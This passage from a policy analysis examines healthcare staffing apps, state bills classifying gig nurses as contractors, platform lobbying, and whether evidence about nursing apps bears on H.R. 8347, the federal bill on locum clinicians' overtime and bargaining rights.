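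The evidence that apps replace permanent jobs was weaker. Jovan Miller, a nursing assistant, testified that she turned to platform work after the University of Wisconsin's hospital system cut her hours. She did not say the hospital had given those hours to an app worker. In Rhode Island, a Clipboard Health lobbyist told legislators, "We do not want to replace jobs."

Wisconsin legislators changed the bill's insurance clause. Under the amended text, a platform would not have to buy accident insurance for workers, but it would have to ensure that they had it or verify that they had workers' compensation. This is somewhat stronger than the AI Now Institute suggests when it says the change relieved platforms of the duty to maintain accident insurance. The session ended in the spring without the bill becoming law.

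### New York's opposite approach

New York's Senate Bill 3355, from 2025, puts "digital health care service platforms" under the state's rules for temporary staffing agencies. The platforms must register each year and report every quarter on how many workers they use and what those workers earn in each type of job. The law doesn't classify the workers as contractors or employees, so a New York nurse still has to rely on the ordinary tests for employment status.

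Tennessee, like New York, includes platforms in its definition of an agency, according to the AI Now Institute's own appendix. The institute nonetheless presents New York as the one state that has taken steps to reject the platforms' approach. New York seems to have covered some platforms before 2025, since the title of its report on agencies for the first quarter of 2024 included "Health Care Technology Platforms".

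The institute also says that Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare have not been operating in New York since the law passed. Its evidence is the health department's list of registered companies for August 2025 to July 2026. But a company that seems to be missing from the list could be registered under another name (Clipboard Health's legal name is Twomagnets), and the list doesn't show whether unregistered companies are filling shifts anyway.

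The evidence shows at most that three platforms had not registered, not that the law drove them out of New York. The institute doesn't say whether they operated there before the law passed. All three had lobbied in the state, but a company may lobby in a state it hopes to enter. ShiftKey also lobbied in New York, and the institute doesn't include it among the absent companies, so the rules may not have kept every platform away.

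### How coordinated the lobbying is

The AI Now Institute describes the bills as part of a "sweeping deregulatory campaign". It found that five of the ten most prominent platforms had lobbied on them, in twelve of the seventeen states.

| Company | States where it lobbied |
|---|---|
| Clipboard Health | Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, Ohio, Rhode Island, Wisconsin |
| ShiftKey | Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio |
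| Kare Technologies | Kansas, Minnesota, Wisconsin |
| CareRev | Illinois, Nevada |
| Nursa | Illinois, Utah |

Much of this comes from state lobbying registers, which can show that a company hired a lobbyist without showing what the lobbyist asked for. New York's register, for example, lists four platforms as lobbying on a law they had little reason to want. The evidence is better in several states. ShiftKey and Clipboard Health testified for Ohio's S.B. 423, Clipboard Health testified in Rhode Island, and Nursa's lawyer spoke in Utah.

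The bills' wording also suggests a shared source. Georgia's and Ohio's both say that a platform can't require "specific equipment, tools, or other supplies", and they use nearly identical language about means and methods and about hiring fees. The legislatures may have worked from a common industry draft, or one may have copied an earlier bill.

The evidence that the companies coordinated is weaker. In Illinois, Minnesota, Ohio and Wisconsin, two or more platforms lobbied on the same exemption bill, but no document shows that they planned this together or divided up the work. The institute identified no platform lobbying in California, Colorado, Louisiana, Pennsylvania or Tennessee.

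Legislators also had reasons of their own. Thirteen of the 20 bills in the appendix had sponsors from both parties. In Nebraska, owners of long-term care facilities supported a bill because they thought staffing agencies were screening workers badly. The bill also defined platforms as users of contractors, which nobody mentioned at the hearing. The institute treats that silence as a sign of how quietly the definitions spread, but it also means the facility owners were asking for more regulation.

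Wells is therefore right that several platforms are seeking similar laws in many states, but they have had limited success so far. Colorado, Iowa and Utah have passed laws that set platforms apart from agencies, and none of these laws exempts platforms from minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance or workers' compensation.

### Lobbying in Washington

ShiftKey reported spending $980,000 on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025, and Clipboard Health reported $160,000 in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. Clipboard Health asked the Labor Department for "worker classification clarification". ShiftKey lobbied both houses of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission on contractor status and other subjects. CareRev, Nursa, Kare and three smaller platforms belong to the Coalition for Workforce Innovation, a business group whose members include Amazon and Uber.

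ShiftKey and the coalition both support the Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act, a federal bill on portable benefits. These benefits belong to the worker and move with her from one company to another. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the worker opens an account, and the companies that pay her can contribute if everyone agrees. Courts and agencies have traditionally treated benefits as a sign of employment, so a company that helps its contractors buy health insurance risks being classified as their employer. The bill would remove that risk.

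Georgia already has a state law under which gig companies' contributions to worker benefit funds can't count toward employee status. Governor Brian Kemp signed it, House Bill 987, on 11 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia Enables Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change* (2026). The law applies to gig companies in general, including Uber and DoorDash.

The case for these laws is that some benefits are better than none, and that the current rule discourages companies from offering any. But the contributions are voluntary and can be small. If a platform contributed 4 percent of the $186 that a nursing assistant earns for an eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour, she would get $7.44. An employer would owe $14.23 in payroll tax on the same shift, before any contribution to unemployment insurance or workers' compensation.

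The Strategic Teams for Organized Response Mobilization (STORM) Act is the federal bill most directly about nursing platforms. It would let the president, during declared emergencies, contract with platforms that use independent contractors, and would protect those platforms from liability when patients are injured. Two North Carolina Republicans introduced it, Ted Budd in the Senate in May 2025 and David Rouzer in the House that December. The AI Now Institute says little is known about the bill's origins and offers no evidence that a platform asked for it. The House version went to a subcommittee in February 2026. Like H.R. 8347, the STORM Act will die on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

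## Does evidence about nurses count against a bill about doctors?

Wells never explains in her written statement how her evidence on nursing apps bears on H.R. 8347. Omar made the connection in her opening remarks. She described temporary nurses who work on the hardest units without enough support, said Congress should not promote "these types of temporary staffing arrangements", and concluded that H.R. 8347 "would do just that".

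An opponent of the bill could draw two conclusions from the evidence on nurses, and either could be true without the other. One is that the bill would harm the doctors and advanced practitioners it covers, much as contractor status harms nurses who work through apps. The other is that the bill would help contractor status spread to nurses, whom it doesn't cover.

### From app nurses to locum clinicians

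The problems that Wells and Omar describe have different causes, and the bill would affect only some of them.

| Problem for app nurses | Main cause | Do locum clinicians face it? | What H.R. 8347 would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime pay | Contractor status | Hourly advanced practitioners can; doctors have no right to overtime anyway | Advanced practitioners could no longer claim it from the hospital |
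| No protection for organizing | Contractor status | Yes | Clinicians at private hospitals could no longer claim it |
| No unemployment insurance or workers' compensation | Contractor status | Yes, if the state treats them as contractors | Nothing |
| Bidding, automated ratings, unexplained pay | The app | Only if they find work through an app | Nothing |
| Little or no orientation | Temporary work | Sometimes | Nothing directly |

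Overtime is the clearest loss, and a nurse practitioner's time sheet and the text of the FLSA are enough to establish it without interviews with nurses. Wells's interviews are most useful on bidding, ratings and supervision, which the bill doesn't address.

Wells says some state bills would help platforms narrow their workers' access to federal wage, union and bargaining rights. That description fits H.R. 8347 better than it fits the state bills. A state legislature can't change who has rights under the FLSA or the NLRA, and her two examples, from Georgia and Ohio, concern state law. Congress can, and H.R. 8347 would. In their April report, Wells and colleagues made the same point about policies that platforms support through a national business coalition, and it fits those policies better than the state bills too.

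Palagashvili argues that the clinicians in the bill are unlike the workers in most misclassification disputes because they are highly educated and well paid. That argument is convincing for doctors and nurse anesthetists but weaker for nurse practitioners, whose median salary of $129,210 works out to about $62 an hour over a full-time year. The registered nurses in the 2024 interviews reported an average of $59 an hour from the apps. The comparison is rough, since a salaried job usually includes benefits and locum rates may be higher than the median, but pay alone doesn't make nurse practitioners very different from the nurses Wells studied.

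Among self-employed advanced practitioners, 17.7 percent hold more than one job, compared with 8.6 percent of those in ordinary employment. Palagashvili sees this as a sign that independent work adds hours that clinicians wouldn't otherwise offer. These practitioners can resemble app nurses in this way, because nurses who take app shifts on top of a hospital job also add hours they wouldn't otherwise offer.

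The bill's supporters also rely on a description of locum work that the bill doesn't require anyone to meet, so a nurse practitioner could qualify without fitting any part of it. Wolfson says locum clinicians choose their assignments, set their availability, move between facilities, negotiate their own contracts and bear business risk. Mackenzie says they "control their hours and practice".

Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs the full committee, said the bill would clarify that locum clinicians "are in fact independent contractors" (Walberg (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Tim Walberg*). If he is right about a particular clinician, she is already a contractor under the ordinary tests, and the bill would only make her status clearer to her and the hospital. Her rights would change only if she now counts as an employee. The bill would therefore harm some hourly advanced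 practitioners, but the evidence on nursing apps provides little information about how many, and even less about doctors.

### Doctors and advanced practitioners on apps

Wells's evidence would become much more relevant if locum clinicians started finding work through apps, as gig nurses do. Locum agencies generally use recruiters, partly because a hospital has to check a doctor's training and record before letting the doctor practice there. These checks can take months, so it is hard to send a new doctor for a single shift the next day. But once several hospitals have approved the same clinician, an app could offer her individual shifts at any of them.

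Nomad Health opened in 2016 as an online marketplace where doctors could find temporary work without a recruiter, but it later focused on travel nurses. ShiftKey has announced plans to expand into therapy and dentistry, according to Wells and colleagues. Dentists count as physicians under H.R. 8347, so a dentist who booked single days through an app could fall within the bill. But ShiftKey may have meant dental hygienists and assistants, whom the bill doesn't cover. Clipboard Health's app now lists jobs for teachers, janitors and chefs.

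Advanced practitioners are the group most likely to move to apps. Wolfson cites CHG figures showing that locum clinicians filled 1.2 percent of job searches for advanced practitioners in 2020 and 8.1 percent in 2024. He says locum work is growing nearly twice as fast among these practitioners as among doctors, although his count of them also includes psychologists and pharmacists.

Suppose an app let nurse practitioners bid for single shifts at urgent care clinics, rated their work and suspended those who canceled too often. The U.S. House of Representatives' *RURAL Healthcare Act* (2026) would cover a nurse practitioner on that app if she had the required contract and spent no more than one continuous year at each clinic. She could not claim overtime from the clinic, even if it controlled her work closely. Wells's findings on bidding and ratings would then be directly relevant to her.

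The bill also leaves some doubt about whether it covers ordinary nursing shifts. Some nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists still take bedside shifts as registered nurses. The bill applies only when they provide "advanced care practitioner services", but it doesn't define that phrase. A shift giving medication on a hospital ward shouldn't count, but a clinic shift that combined routine nursing with some prescribing would be harder to classify.

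### How an exemption could spread

Wells and colleagues worry that courts and legislators will borrow state definitions of platform nurses as contractors. That concern could also apply to a federal law. An exemption for doctors could be copied into other laws and still cover only doctors, so it would affect nurses only if it were extended to other workers.

The federal family leave law takes its definition of "employee" from the FLSA, and Ohio's constitution does the same for the state minimum wage. A hospital could argue that a clinician whom H.R. 8347 excludes from the FLSA is excluded from those protections too. The clinician could reply that Congress named only two laws. The answer would usually matter little, because workers need a year with an employer to qualify for family leave and few advanced practitioners earn close to the minimum wage.

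Courts don't always borrow a definition from another law, however. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), an insurance agent claimed to be an employee under the federal law on benefit plans. The Supreme Court refused to apply the FLSA's broad meaning of "employee" because the benefits law lacked the wording on which that meaning is based. It used the narrower common-law test instead.

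A Massachusetts case comes closer to what Wells and colleagues fear, because language in a licensing law defeated a claim under a wage law. In *Monell v. Boston Pads* (2015), real estate salespeople claimed to be employees under the state's ABC test. The state's highest court ruled that the test didn't apply to them. The real estate licensing law allowed brokers to take on salespeople as contractors but also required brokers to supervise them, so no broker could have satisfied the test.

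A nursing platform could try the same argument in a state whose registration law describes its nurses as contractors. Its case would be weaker if the law did so only "for the purposes of this chapter", the kind of wording Wells and colleagues say is typical. The Massachusetts licensing law also conflicted directly with the ABC test, whereas a platform can usually register with the state and still pay its nurses as employees.

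None of this lets a court add registered nurses to H.R. 8347, which lists the professions it covers. Courts have resisted expanding such lists. In *Belt v. EmCare*, the Fifth Circuit refused to extend the FLSA's special treatment of doctors to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, even though they do some of the same work.

Legislators are freer to extend an exemption, but California's have done so unevenly. The state exempted doctors from its ABC test in 2019 and added many other occupations in 2020, including translators and many musicians. Begay complains that advanced practitioners still have no such protection. Seven years after exempting doctors, the state has not exempted nurse practitioners, let alone nursing assistants.

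Drafters in Congress have reused the definition of a locum clinician several times. The Lobby News' *Health Care Provider Shortage Minimization Act of 2023* describes a tax bill with the same limit of one continuous year at one site. Buddy Carter then used the definition in a 2025 tax bill and a February 2026 employment law bill, and Owens used it in a bill that April. This supports the claim that drafters borrow wording, but the definition's use did not expand steadily, since Owens applied it to two federal laws after Carter had applied it to seven.

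Neither Carter's employment bill nor Owens's original and revised texts include registered nurses. Wolfson wants to add pharmacists, so the pressure to widen the list has been for another highly trained profession.

If enacted, H.R. 8347 could still help nursing platforms politically. Kare Technologies has already cited Colorado's law to legislators in Kansas, and a lobbyist could similarly tell Congress that it had accepted contractor status for nurse practitioners. But a majority that wanted to exempt nurses wouldn't need the precedent. The committee has approved other bills that have supporters in common with H.R. 8347 but don't share its definition. On the day it approved H.R. 8347, it also voted 18 to 15 for a bill excluding some stock awards from overtime calculations and another narrowing when a franchise company counts as an employer, according to the House Education and Workforce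 Committee Democrats' record of the session.

The argument that H.R. 8347 would lead to contractor status for nurses is therefore speculative. The Labor Department's new FLSA rule offers the platforms more immediate help, since it will cover app nurses from 22 January 2027 even if the bill isn't changed.

### The hearing and the reaction

Other witnesses at Wells's hearing stressed that locum work and gig nursing are not the same, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *House subcommittee hears competing views on HR 8347* (2026). The summary refers only to "several witnesses" and doesn't give their reasons. It also reports that when Walberg asked whether legal uncertainty discourages hospitals from using locum clinicians, witnesses agreed that cautious lawyers sometimes advise against it. The summary mentions no question to Wells, but it is too brief and error-prone to show that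 nobody asked her one.

The written statements are more informative, and they show that the bill's supporters disagree about whether locum work is a special case. Begay treats it as an exception. She says state laws aimed at the gig economy fail to separate "fundamentally different types of temporary work arrangements", and that the bill "does not take sides" in the wider debate. Wolfson treats locum clinicians as part of an independent workforce of 72.9 million Americans, by one industry estimate. Mackenzie likewise compares them to contractors "in many other occupations".

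A nursing platform could use Wolfson's reasoning more easily than Begay's. Like locum clinicians, nursing assistants on ShiftKey choose their assignments, set their availability and move between facilities. But they have much less power to negotiate a contract, and few run anything like an independent practice. The platforms would therefore gain a useful argument if Congress passed the bill because flexible hours are enough to justify contractor status, but they would gain little if it passed the bill because locum clinicians can negotiate contracts and run independent practices.

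Wells's evidence had little visible effect on the debate that followed. Six days after the hearing, SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, published an article on the bill. The article reported the industry's view that locum clinicians are not just another category of gig worker. It quoted Omar and the other three witnesses but did not mention Wells.

Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the full committee, didn't take up her argument either. In *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott* (2026), he told the July meeting that the bill would strip clinicians of overtime, bargaining rights and other protections, and would distract from the damage that Republican budget cuts were doing to rural hospitals. He didn't mention nursing apps or suggest that the exemption might spread to nurses.

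Nursing unions were addressing gig work well before the bill existed. National Nurses United held a webinar on "Uber for Nurses" in 2022, the year of California's proposed ballot measure, and in 2023 pointed out the political parallels with Uber. Its campaign concerned nursing platforms, so it is not evidence of the union's position on H.R. 8347.

The interests of locum agencies and gig nurses conflict more directly in New York. Begay objects to the quarterly reports, which appear to be part of the system that Wells and colleagues praise for making nursing platforms disclose what they pay. New York could address Begay's objection by adding a column for contractors' fees, and still keep the disclosure. H.R. 8347 would leave that choice to the state.
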